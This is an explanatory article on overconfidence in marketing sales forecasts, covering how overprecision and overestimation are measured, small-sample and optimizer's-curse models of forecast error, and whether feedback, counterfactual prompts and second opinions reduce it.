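# Overconfidence in marketing forecasts, and how far feedback and counterfactual reasoning reduce it

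## What overconfidence in a sales forecast is and how it is measured

Overconfidence in forecasting means trusting a forecast more than the facts justify, or expecting a better result than they justify. It matters to businesses because they commit money to a sales forecast long before they learn whether it was right. In *Managing Overconfidence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1992), the decision researchers J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker describe a leading American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales when it was planning a new factory. The staff projected 23 to 35 units a day, and the company designed a highly automated plant to suit that range. Then a worldwide recession took sales well below 23 a day, and the plant ran far under its breakeven point at a heavy loss. Russo and Schoemaker argue that the range, which the staff had stated with confidence,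 was much too narrow.

### Three errors under one name

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated three errors that researchers had been treating as one. Overestimation is expecting a better result than occurs, for example in sales or in one's own performance. Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among others than one's results justify. Overprecision is being surer of a forecast than its accuracy warrants, which a forecaster can do without being optimistic.

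Moore and Healy put the same definitions in terms of probability. They treat a forecaster's beliefs as a probability distribution over possible results. She overestimates if the mean of that distribution is above the actual result. She overplaces herself if she expects a bigger lead over others than she turns out to have. She is overprecise if the distribution is narrower than it should be, wherever it is centred.

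A single product launch can show how the three differ. Suppose a company launches a kettle that sells 10,000 units in its first year, while a rival's new kettle sells 12,000. Suppose also that in nine out of ten comparable launches, sales were within 40% of the company's forecast. A sound 90% prediction interval (a range that should contain the outcome with 90% probability) would then extend about 40% either side of the best guess. The following three forecasts each have one fault.

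| Fault | Expected sales | 90% interval | Expected sales of rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overprecision | 10,000 | 9,500 to 10,500 | 12,000 |
| Overestimation | 13,000 | 7,800 to 18,200 | 15,000 |
| Overplacement | 10,000 | 6,000 to 14,000 | 7,000 |

The overprecise manager forecasts sales exactly, so her interval contains the true figure, but she is lucky, because nothing in the company's record supports a margin of 5%. The manager who overestimates is 3,000 units too high, but he gives an interval of the right width and correctly expects to trail the rival by 2,000. Moore and Healy measure overplacement by subtracting a person's actual lead from the lead that person expected. The last manager expected to be 3,000 units ahead and finished 2,000 behind, so the overplacement is 3,000 − (−2,000) = 5,000 units. The subtraction matters because a manager whose kettle does outsell the rival's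 is right to rank it first.

In practice, the errors can also occur separately, and sometimes they run in opposite directions. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, participants overestimated themselves, scoring 0.71 on average but believing, before they saw the answers, that they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they slightly underestimated themselves, scoring 8.86 and believing they had scored 8.64. Yet they tended to think they had done worse than others on the hard quizzes and better than others on the easy ones. Moore and Healy attribute this to people knowing their own results imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they guess closer to what they had expected beforehand, especially about others.

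Business decisions seem to show a similar pattern. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes a 2007 experiment on market entry in which too many people entered when an industry looked easy to compete in, and too few when it looked hard. Collins also warns against using evidence of one error to explain another. For example, most drivers think they are better than average, but that is not evidence that a chief executive overestimated the gains from a merger.

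### Scoring a set of forecasts

Researchers use two main measures, depending on whether the forecaster gives a probability or an interval. Both assess calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches what happened over a number of forecasts. As *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) explains, if you assign a probability of 80% to many statements, 80% of them should turn out true. If only 70% do, you are overconfident, and if 95% do, you are underconfident.

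For probability judgments, the usual measure is

overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct.

Suppose a manager predicts whether each of ten launches will reach a first-year sales target, and says how sure she is of each prediction. She is 90% sure of four, 80% sure of four and 60% sure of two, so her mean confidence is 80%. Six of the ten predictions, or 60%, turn out right. Her overconfidence is her mean confidence minus the percentage she got right, which is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

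For comparison, Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that Lee Ross and his colleagues found gaps of roughly 10 to 15 points in experments where people made more than 10,000 predictions about their own and others' behaviour. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events and found overconfidence of only about 3 points. They had chosen the question formats, incentives and participants to get good calibration, so their figure is closer to what forecasters can achieve than to what an ordinary sales meeting produces.

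Overconfidence in some predictions can cancel out underconfidence in others when they are averaged. Suppose a manager is 90% sure of ten predictions and gets seven right, then 60% sure of another ten and gets eight right. Her mean confidence is 75%, and so is her proportion correct. The formula gives zero, although she was 20 points overconfident in the first group and 20 points underconfident in the second. Researchers therefore also plot a calibration curve, which shows the proportion correct at each level of stated confidence. They can then square each group's gap and average the squares, weighting by the number of predictions. This manager would get 0.04, where perfect calibration gives 0. Squaring stops the errors from cancelling but also removes their sign, so the squared score is best read alongside the original formula, which shows whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident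 on average.

According to Moore and Healy, yes-or-no predictions also make it impossible to separate overprecision from overestimation, because being too sure that an answer is right also means overrating one's own score. Overestimation here means overrating one's accuracy as a forecaster, not the product's sales, so a manager who is too sure that a launch will fail is still overestimating.

Intervals get around this. The hit rate is the share of prediction intervals that contain the outcome, and the measure is

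overprecision = stated probability − hit rate.

If a manager gives 90% intervals for the sales of ten launches and actual sales fall inside five of them, the hit rate is 50% and the manager's overconfidence is 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points. That hit rate is within the typical range for 90% intervals, which McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) put at 30% to 60% in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. Russo and Schoemaker found similar hit rates when they asked professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management about their own fields. The professionals' 90% and 95% intervals typically had hit rates of 40% to 60%.

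A low hit rate can come from intervals that are centred in the wrong place, as well as from intervals that are too narrow. If all five of the manager's misses were launches that sold less than the bottom of her range, she is probably forecasting too high, and moving every interval down would help. If some sold more than the top and others less than the bottom, the intervals are more likely to be too narrow. Anyone correcting a marketing department's forecasts needs to know which problem to fix, and can't tell from the hit rate alone.

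### What a miss proves, and what a wide interval costs

A single missed forecast is weak evidence of overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that if someone gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and it turns out false, that alone does not discredit the judgment. But if someone gives a 70% chance to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, the judgments are clearly flawed. The number of sales forecasts available to check falls between these extremes, usually closer to one.

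If a perfectly calibrated manager gives 90% intervals for the sales of ten launches, actual sales will fall outside one of them on average. Chance alone will give her two or more misses in about 26% of such sets, so eight hits out of ten are no reason to call her overconfident. Five hits out of ten are stronger evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated manager would do that badly only about once in 600 sets. These figures assume that the launches are independent, and often they aren't. A recession can reduce sales of all the products launched in a year, and ten misses caused by one recession are much weaker evidence of overconfidence than ten independent misses.

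In the factory case, sales fell outside the range once, in a worldwide recession. The staff may well have been overprecise, and Russo and Schoemaker had reasons from other studies to think such errors common, but this one episode can't establish it. Nobody can score the range of 23 to 35 units, either, without knowing what probability the staff attached to it. The case does show how expensive a narrow range can be when a company builds only for sales within it.

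Making every interval wider would raise the hit rate but make the forecasts less useful. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $500,000. Estimates of $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000 are both hits, but only the narrow one is much help in deciding what to bid. People will even accept a miss for the sake of precision. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) offered respondents two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and told them that the true number was 159. Although only the wide estimate was correct, 90% preferred the narrow one.

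Yaniv and Foster think that forecasters respond to this preference. A listener can appreciate a precise forecast at once but can check its accuracy only later, if at all. They asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions, and the intervals contained the answer 43% of the time. A separate group answered as if a friend had asked the questions in casual conversation, with whatever precision felt comfortable. The two groups' intervals did not differ significantly in width. People asked for 95% certainty seem to give about the same range they would have given anyway.

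Yaniv and Foster calculated how many times wider each person's 95% intervals would have had to be to contain the right answer 95% of the time. The median factor was 17 and the lowest was 5. These intervals were for trivia questions, so we can't assume the same factors hold for sales forecasts. As an illustration, though, widening the factory's range of 23 to 35 units a day by the lowest factor would give a range of roughly 0 to 59, which is too wide to be much use in designing a plant.

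A forecaster can also cheat to get a hit rate that matches the stated confidence. The philosopher Kevin Dorst notes that someone who has to give ten 90% intervals can make nine of them too wide to miss and choose an absurd tenth that is certain to be wrong. For example, a forecaster could say that nine products will each sell between zero and infinity units and that the tenth will sell between one and two. The hit rate would be exactly 90%, but the forecasts would be useless. A study that reports better hit rates after training therefore also needs to report the width of the intervals, and preferably the distance from their midpoints to the true values.

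Judging forecasters only by their hit rate, the share of their intervals that contain the true value, can miss the benefits of expertise. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and university students about the technology industry and about the students' university, so that each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Experts had hit rates no better than novices. The experts' intervals were closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects cancelled out.

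### Limited reasoning, and two possible remedies

Much of the research on why experienced managers give ranges that are too narrow starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people reason with limited information, memory, time and computing ability. The economist Herbert Simon proposed it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to replace the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows nearly everything relevant and can calculate the best course of action. Simon applied the idea to chess. Sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, but with a few sensible shortcuts he needed to examine fewer than 100. A manager who forecasts sales similarly has to limit the number of possible futures she considers. This is reasonable, but a future she never considers, such as a worldwide recession, does not widen her range. Other accounts are more specific,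 including a model in which narrow ranges come from the small samples of cases that people hold in mind.

A manager can easily leave out the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases. If she is focused on the merits of one kettle, she may never ask how many new kettles fail. New businesses often fail. Collins cites a study of American manufacturers in which over 60% of entrants were gone within five years and almost 80% within ten. Knowing the base rate does not remove all the uncertainty. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from chance from uncertainty that comes from one's own lack of knowledge. Records of similar launches show how much results vary, but the manager may still be unsure which launches count as similar, and her interval should be wider for that reason.

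Forecast errors have two parts. Bias is the average error in one direction, and noise is the scatter of errors around that average. If four forecasts are each 20% above sales, they have a bias of 20% and no noise. If they miss by +30%, −30%, +10% and −10%, the bias is zero and the noise is large. A forecast that exceeds actual sales is an over-forecast, so the first set contains four and the second two. A company that knows its bias can subtract it from its forecasts. Noise can't be subtracted, but a company can reduce it by averaging several people's forecasts, which is part of what Moore and colleagues taught their forecasters to do.

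Mahajan's 1992 study of marketing predictions examined feedback as one of two remedies. With outcome feedback, a forecaster learns what happened, for example that the kettle sold 10,000 units. With calibration feedback, she learns how her stated confidence compared with her accuracy over many forecasts, for example that five of her last ten 90% intervals contained actual sales. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), distinguished between the two in an experiment in which people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Few marketing managers get that much practice. A company with three launches a year needs more than three years to collect ten results, and until then its managers have mostly outcome feedback from individual launches.

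The other remedy is counterfactual reasoning, which in this research means thinking, before the outcome is known, about how or why a forecast could be wrong. A manager who expects to sell 10,000 kettles might ask what would have to happen for sales to stop at 4,000. But INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence* reports that some people lose confidence needlessly when they consider all the reasons they could be wrong, so a well-calibrated forecaster can end up underconfident. The article suggests that managers ask themselves what they don't know.

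Psychologists also use "counterfactual" for thoughts about how a past event might have gone differently, as when a manager decides after a poor year that the kettle would have sold if it had come out before Christmas. Her task differs from that of a forecaster, who has to imagine failure while success still looks likely, because she already knows the result and is looking for what could have changed it.

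## Models of why forecasters overstate their accuracy

*A Behavioral Model of Forecasting* (Tong and Feiler, 2017) describes a forecaster who imagines a handful of possible outcomes and treats their average and spread as those of real demand. She does the arithmetic correctly and doesn't favor any particular answer, but her ranges are much too narrow because she doesn't allow for the outcomes she left out. A manager who widened her ranges to allow for them could get the width right even if she thought of only a few outcomes.

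### A forecast from a few imagined outcomes

Suppose demand for a product varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ, and the forecaster knows neither figure. She thinks of n possible outcomes, x₁ to xₙ. In the model, each is an independent random draw from real demand, so she is more likely to think of likely outcomes than unlikely ones. The draws represent the few launches she happens to remember if the company has launched many similar products, or scenarios she makes up if it hasn't. Tong and Feiler expect n to be below seven, and cite working-memory research suggesting two to five for complicated matters.

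Her sales forecast, m, is the average of the imagined outcomes. The variance she perceives, s², is their average squared distance from m:

m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

s² = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / n

The perceived variance is too small because the imagined outcomes lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. If she could measure their squared distances from μ, these would average σ². She measures from m instead, which is the point that makes the total squared distance smallest, and this lowers the result by (m − μ)². That quantity averages σ²/n, so

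average s² = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(n − 1)/n.

She also overlooks the error in m. A different handful of outcomes would have given her a different forecast, but she treats the one she has as the true mean. Her forecast will miss partly because sales vary around μ and partly because m is not μ:

average squared error = σ² + σ²/n = σ²(n + 1)/n.

The first result divided by the second is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is the fraction of her actual squared error that she expects. With three imagined outcomes, she expects half of it. As n grows, the fraction approaches 1, and she approaches the perfectly rational forecaster of standard theory.

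A sound 90% interval for the kettle ran from 6,000 to 14,000 units, which implies a standard deviation of about 2,430 if demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10,000. A manager imagines sales of 8,000, 9,000 and 11,500 and forecasts the average, 9,500. The three outcomes lie 1,500, 500 and 2,000 units from her forecast, which gives a perceived standard deviation of about 1,470. Her 90% interval is 9,500 plus or minus 1.645 times that figure, or roughly 7,080 to 11,920. Actual sales would fall inside it about 67% of the time.

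Other sets of three would give her better or worse intervals. Averaged over all of them, a nominal 90% interval contains a new outcome only about 64% of the time. The gap between the new outcome and m, divided by s√2, follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The interval contains the outcome if this ratio is within 1.645/√2, or 1.163, of zero, which has a probability of 1.163/√(2 + 1.163²), or 0.64. Tong and Feiler give about 75% because they fix the perceived variance at its average. Letting it vary from one set to the next lowers the figure, because very narrow intervals miss more additional outcomes than very wide ones capture.

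| Outcomes imagined | Squared error she expects, as a share of the actual | Hit rate of her 90% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33% | 48% |
| 3 | 50% | 64% |
| 5 | 67% | 75% |
| 7 | 75% | 80% |
| 20 | 90% | 87% |

The general result doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) presents a later model in which people take an interval directly from the outcomes they imagine. Someone who imagines five outcomes might use the second lowest and second highest as the ends of a 60% interval, since three of the five lie within it. But if the draws are independent, a new outcome is equally likely to land in any of the six gaps below, between and above the five values, and only two of those gaps are inside the interval. The hit rate is therefore 33%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

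Small samples also explain how a manager can ignore the risk of a recession. If a recession comes one year in ten, a manager who imagines three futures will leave it out 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If it appears in one of the three, she will treat it as a one-in-three risk. In Tong and Feiler's more extreme example, a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and forecasters each imagine five outcomes. About 95% of them act as if the disaster can't happen, and nearly all the rest act as if it had a 20% chance.

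### How well the model fits

If people imagine two or three outcomes, the model predicts that their 90% intervals will contain the true value 48% to 64% of the time. The usual hit rate is 30% to 60%, so the model explains the upper part of that range but not the lower. In the experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people's 90% ranges for their first estimates contained only about 30% to 34% of the true values. No number of imagined outcomes fits that result, because two outcomes already give 48% and one gives a range with no width. Some of the overprecision must have another source. The model assumes that people's imagined outcomes come from the true distribution, and the most likely explanation is that they don't. Tong and Feiler call this assumption strong and note that some outcomes are harder to imagine than others.

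The closest tests come from the Swedish psychologists who developed the "naive sampling model" of confidence intervals, on which Tong and Feiler built. In *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004) taught 26 people the incomes of 136 fictitious companies, with feedback. Half the participants went through the companies twice and half four times. The extra training improved their best guesses but not the calibration of their intervals. A simulation with five remembered companies fitted both groups best, which suggests that calibration depends on how many cases people can hold in mind at once rather than how many they have seen. However, the model did not predict the difference in interval width between the groups, and each group had only 13 people.

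Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found further support in four experiments. Their participants sometimes guessed values that, when asked, they knew to be the least likely of all. This is easier to explain if they were averaging a few remembered cases than if they were consulting the whole distribution, because the average of a high case and a low one can be a value that rarely occurs.

The model also explains why people judge other people's forecasts more accurately than their own. When a manager assesses a colleague's forecast, she adds the squared distance between that forecast and her own m to the variance she perceives. On average, her perceived variance is too small by σ²/n, but the squared distance is too large by the same amount because her own m is off target, so the two errors cancel. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin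 and Winman, 2003) describes a matching pattern in earlier data. People are extremely overconfident when they produce their own intervals but often fairly realistic when they only have to give a probability.

Research by Soll and colleagues suggests that the two errors in Tong and Feiler's model may not be equally important. They asked people to spread probability over ranges of a quantity, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in an American city. They scored how concentrated each answer was, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for everything in one range. In an experiment with 594 people, the answers averaged 0.435 and the real distributions 0.404, so people judged the variation in the world about right. But they often put the peak in the wrong place, and they made almost no allowance for that possibility. To be well calibrated, they would have needed a score of 0.238. In the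 model, each error contributes σ²/n. The concentration scores are not variances, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people overstate their accuracy mainly because they overlook the error in their own best guess.

The model also predicts that forecasters will sometimes overstate their error. Suppose the manager imagines three typical months of sales and scales them to the length of the period she is forecasting. Tong and Feiler show that she will understate her error for periods shorter than three months and overstate it for longer ones, because she ignores that good and bad months offset each other. For a full year, the squared error she expects would be 60% too large. This result requires each month's sales to be independent of the last, which is rarely true for a new product. For example, a new kettle that sells badly in January will probably sell badly in February too.

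### How choosing a product makes its forecast too high

The forecaster in this model is overprecise but not optimistic. Her errors average zero, so her forecasts would be right on average if a company launched products at random. But companies choose which products to launch, and Feiler and Tong (2022), in *From Noise to Bias*, showed that when a manager forecasts several products and launches the one with the highest forecast, noise in the forecasts becomes an upward bias in the forecast she acts on. A forecast can be high because demand is high or because its error happens to be positive, and the highest of several forecasts is likely to be high partly because of error.

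Suppose a manager forecasts sales for two products and chooses the one with the higher forecast. Each product would sell 1,000 units, and her forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 200 units. The higher forecast equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The two forecasts average 1,000 units in the long run. The gap has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 units, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 times that, or 226. The manager therefore over-forecasts the product she chooses by half of 226, or about 113 units, on average.

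With five such products, the over-forecast rises to about 233 units, because the highest of five independent normal errors averages 1.163 standard deviations. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an over-forecast of about two standard deviations for 30 options, which is about 400 units here.

These sizes depend on the assumptions, but the direction of the bias does not. Tong and Feiler prove this without assuming equal demand or normal errors. The manager picks the product with the highest forecast, so its forecast is at least as high as that of the true best seller. Its true demand is no higher than the best seller's, so its over-forecast is at least as large. Which product is the true best seller doesn't depend on the forecasts, so the error in that product's forecast averages zero. The chosen product's over-forecast therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever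 the manager has some chance of picking the wrong product.

The bias shrinks if one product really is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler named the effect in their 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, and in a 2007 correction they calculated how much it shrinks for three options with evenly spaced true values. The following table converts their results to forecasts with a standard deviation of 200 units.

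| Gap between the products' true demand | Chance of choosing the best seller | Average over-forecast of the chosen product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 170 |
| 200 | 73% | 108 |
| 400 | 92% | 42 |
| 600 | 98% | 14 |

The original paper understated the second over-forecast by more than half. The corrected figures matter for a company choosing among promising products, because they show that the bias is still substantial when the manager picks the right product nearly three times out of four. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that picking the highest forecast may be sound even though the estimate of its value is too optimistic. The optimism does harm when the company orders stock or builds a factory to match that estimate.

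The two models can be combined. A manager who averages three imagined outcomes for each kettle makes forecasts with a standard deviation of 2,430/√3, or about 1,400 units. If she compares five kettles that would each sell 10,000 units and launches the one with the highest forecast, she will over-forecast its sales by about 1,630 units on average, or 16%, even if she isn't enthusiastic about any of them.

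Averaging in a second forecast can remove part of the bias. Suppose a colleague who played no part in the choice also forecasts the product that the manager picked from five. The manager's forecast is 233 units too high on average. If the colleague's forecast is independent and unbiased, averaging the two halves the over-forecast to about 116 units. Using the colleague's forecast alone would remove the bias completely, but its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, would be 200 units, compared with about 167 for the average and 268 for the manager's forecast alone.

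The company could also shrink the winning forecast towards the average of similar products, an adjustment of the kind Smith and Winkler recommend. If true demand varies between products with a standard deviation of 300 units, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 200, only 300²/(300² + 200²), or 69%, of the variation in forecasts reflects real differences. A forecast of 1,500 for a product in a category that averages 1,000 should therefore come down to about 1,350. However, the company has to know both standard deviations to do this, and a company with few launches may not.

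### Favourites, wishes and the need for approval

An older explanation of overconfidence is that people search for evidence on one side. Unlike the two models above, it assumes that the forecaster favours an answer. The manager forms an early opinion that the kettle will sell, and then looks mainly for evidence that supports it. Suppose she imagines three outcomes, as before, but dismisses the lowest as unrealistic. Her forecast will now be about 1,030 units too high on average, even if the kettle is the only product she considers. Imagining more outcomes corrects the forecaster in Tong and Feiler's model, but it won't help her. If she imagined a very large number and dismissed the lowest third, her forecast would be about 1,330 units too high.

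One-sided search can also produce forecasts that are too low, if the manager expects early on that the product will fail. Researchers have sometimes treated overconfidence itself as evidence of one-sided search, which makes the explanation circular. Records of what forecasters looked at and what they ignored would be better evidence.

In the motivated belief account, the manager expects the kettle to succeed because she would like it to, or because she enjoys thinking of herself as a good judge of kettles. Her error should then depend on her stake in the product, so she should over-forecast her own kettle more than a colleague's. Small samples would produce the same errors for both. Differences between people are less useful for separating the accounts. *Overconfidence and positive illusions* (Hilton et al., 2011) reviews evidence that overconfidence in interval estimates is a stable trait,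 but either a lasting limit on memory or a lasting wish to think well of oneself could produce such a trait.

Forecasters may predict higher sales than they actually expect. Kahn argues in *Identifying the Biases in New Product Forecasting* that product managers tend to raise their forecasts to get new products approved. For example, a manager might forecast sales of 13,000 units for a kettle she expects to sell 10,000.

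### What each account predicts about the remedies

| Cause of the error | Feedback | Counterfactual prompt | Second opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few imagined outcomes | Single outcomes do little; calibration feedback could teach her to widen her ranges | Widens the range by adding an outcome she had left out | Reduces noise, and a colleague judges her range better than she does |
| Choosing the highest forecast | Past launches reveal an average over-forecast, which the company can subtract | No reliable effect | Halves the over-forecast if the errors are independent |
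| One-sided search | Little effect while she goes on looking only for support | Large effect, because it supplies the missing side | Helps if the colleague doesn't share her favourite |
| Motivated belief | Little effect if she can explain her misses away | Small effect, because she can dismiss the reasons she thinks of | Helps if the colleague has no stake in the product |

If managers inflate forecasts to win approval, correcting their beliefs should have no effect, because those beliefs don't cause the inflation. Kahn recommends making the assumptions behind a forecast visible and getting forecasts from outside experts.

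Calibration feedback looks more promising than outcome feedback if small samples cause overconfidence. Another sales figure adds a case to a manager's memory, but she will still recall only a few cases when she makes her next forecast. If she learns that her 90% intervals contain the actual figure 64% of the time, she can make them wider. An interval based on three imagined outcomes would need to be about two and a half times as wide to reach 90%. She could apply that rule without changing how she thinks about products.

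Selection makes feedback harder to interpret. A company learns how many units its launched products sold, but not how many the rejected ones would have sold. Its records can therefore show a run of over-forecasts by a manager whose forecasts are unbiased, and the company may wrongly conclude that she is optimistic. A correction based on those records will also be wrong if the number of candidate products changes. Subtracting 113 units, the right amount for two equal products, would remove less than half the bias when she chooses among five. The gaps in the records may affect the manager too. Peter Juslin, reporting on his group's research, says that people who get feedback on only some cases fill in the missing outcomes from their own beliefs. A manager who assumes that every rejected product would have failed will think her choices were better than they were.

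In the small-sample model, a counterfactual prompt can improve a forecaster's range but make her best guess worse. Suppose the manager who imagined sales of 8,000, 9,000 and 11,500 is asked what could go wrong, and she thinks of a rival's price cut that holds sales to 4,000. Her 90% interval now runs from about 3,680 to 12,570 and would contain actual sales about 85% of the time, up from 67%. But her forecast drops from 9,500 to 8,125, further from the true mean of 10,000, because she was asked for a bad outcome instead of a typical one. If she had dismissed the bad outcomes beforehand, as in one-sided search, the same prompt would have improved both the interval and the forecast.

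Asking for more outcomes of every kind avoids that slant. Tong and Feiler mention that the asset manager BlackRock encourages its employees to consider 20 scenarios before forming an opinion. Twenty independent draws would raise the hit rate of 90% intervals to 87%, but the actual gain may be smaller because one imagined scenario tends to suggest the next. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) point out in *The samplr package* that dependent samples carry less information than independent ones. If each scenario has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 20 of them estimate the average about as precisely as seven independent ones would.

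Some experimental results also cast doubt on the idea that considering more outcomes reduces overconfidence. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences, and asked some of them to give a probability for every possible outcome. To the researchers' surprise, this usually increased overconfidence, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed. But Soll and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which the same kind of question produced better-calibrated ranges than asking for a single interval. The results may not conflict, since the first concerns confidence in a particular prediction and the second concerns the width of a range.

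Reminding people of their ignorance is not enough either. In another experiment, Soll and colleagues asked people to pick the most common of five ranges and estimate the chance that a randomly chosen case would fall in it. The average estimate was 41%, but the true figure was 28%. Asking people how confident they were that they had picked the right range made no difference overall. Those with little confidence gave lower probabilities, as they should. But those with high confidence gave probabilities above people's estimates of the share of cases in the most common range, which makes no statistical sense, because the chance of a case falling in a range can't exceed that range's share of all cases, however sure someone is that it is the most common.

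Second opinions help in every row of the table, but only if the second person's errors are different. If both managers rely on the same flawed market survey and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the colleague's forecast of the chosen product will also be too high, by about 116 units. Averaging will then leave an over-forecast of 174 units, instead of the 116 that would remain if their errors were independent. *From Noise to Bias* separates noise in the information from noise in how each person interprets it. Averaging the forecasts of two people with the same information can cancel some of the noise in interpretation, but not the noise in the information. A company also should not simply follow the more confident manager. In Tong and Feiler's model, a narrow range does not indicate an accurate forecast, because the average and spread of a small sample are independent when demand is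 normally distributed.

### Telling the accounts apart

The derivations prove what follows if managers forecast in a certain way, but not that managers do so. Nobody observes how many outcomes a manager imagines, so researchers infer the number from the width of her ranges. This makes a good fit between a model and her forecasts weaker evidence for the model than it looks. For example, a hit rate of 64% could come from imagining three well-chosen outcomes or ten that are all overly optimistic. The models also can't provide the correlation between two managers' errors, which determines how much a second opinion helps.

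Selection, one-sided search, motivated belief and inflating forecasts to win approval could each explain why a company's launches sold 10% less than forecast. The company could distinguish selection from the other three by choosing at random which of several closely matched products to launch. If selection is the only cause, the forecasts for products chosen this way will be right on average. If any of the other three contributes, they will still be too high.

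## Mahajan's study of marketing predictions and laboratory experiments on feedback

Jayashree Mahajan's *The Overconfidence Effect in Marketing Management Predictions* (Journal of Marketing Research, 1992) examined how expertise affects overconfidence in marketing predictions, and tried feedback and counterfactual reasoning as remedies. Mahajan and J. C. Whitney had already written about calibration in strategic decisions in a 1987 working paper, which Russo and Schoemaker cite in MIT Sloan Management Review. A later paper, *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, cites the 1992 study in a single clause, as evidence that expertise, and the feeling of knowledge that comes with it, tends to make people's judgments more precise. The clause gives no figures and doesn't mention the remedies, so it doesn't show how well either worked on marketing predictions. Most other laboratory experiments on feedback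 used simpler questions, such as which of two cities is larger.

More precise judgments are a problem only if precision grows faster than accuracy. Suppose a newcomer and an experienced manager both give 90% intervals for kettle sales. The newcomer's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4,000 units, and her intervals extend 4,000 units either side of her best guess. The manager's errors have a standard deviation of only 2,000 units, but her intervals extend just 1,500 either side. If the errors are normally distributed, the newcomer's intervals will contain actual sales 68% of the time and the manager's 55%. The manager is the better forecaster, but she is more overprecise because her intervals fall further short of 90%.

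Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found a weak version of this pattern. They asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts for 90% intervals for the populations of large cities. Analysts tended to give slightly narrower intervals for cities they knew better, and those intervals were slightly less likely to contain the true figure. Familiarity's correlation averaged −0.11 with interval width and −0.14 with whether the interval contained the true figure.

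Experts may also respond badly to criticism. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes six studies, using data that include chief financial officers' predictions of stock market returns and baseball umpires' calls. Experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions after being told they had been wrong. If marketing managers behave the same way, the most experienced ones could become more confident in their next forecast after a bad launch.

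### Why managers learn so little from past launches

Some professionals seem to learn from results. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters all get regular feedback on their judgments and show little or no overconfidence. Weather forecasters now also state a probability of rain. Russo and Schoemaker note that early in the twentieth century, forecasters said only whether it would rain. A forecaster who gives no probability can count her misses, but she can't find out whether she was too sure. A marketing manager who writes "10,000 units" in a plan, with no range, is in the same position.

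Even managers who state a range get very few results to check it against. Suppose a manager's 90% intervals contain actual sales only half the time. If she has three independent launches in a year, there is a 50% chance that at least two of her intervals will contain actual sales, and she may see nothing wrong. With the same number of launches, 27% of perfectly calibrated managers will have at least one miss, and some of them may widen intervals that were already the right width. First-year sales also take a year to arrive, and by then a manager has probably made her next set of forecasts.

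When a product sells badly, there are usually several possible reasons. A kettle might sell 6,000 units instead of 10,000 because the price was too high, a retailer went bankrupt or a rival cut its prices. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, suggest that entrepreneurs can stay overconfident by blaming outside events. Such an excuse can be true and still lead a manager to the wrong conclusion. The retailer's bankruptcy may have reduced her sales by 4,000, but a 90% interval should allow for events like bankruptcies.

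Kelly and Mandel, citing a 1989 paper by Hoch and Loewenstein, warn that outcome feedback can add to overconfidence through hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that one had foreseen it. A manager who forecast sales of 10,000 kettles might learn that the company sold 6,000 and remember having expected about 8,000. If she always remembers her forecasts as halfway between what she said and what happened, she will remember her errors as half their real size. If she then uses those remembered errors to set her next 90% intervals, the intervals will contain actual sales only about 59% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

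People can also misremember their results. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023) studied managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament for high rewards and learned after each round how they had done relative to the others. The managers still predicted better results than they got. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and the two errors tended to occur in the same people.

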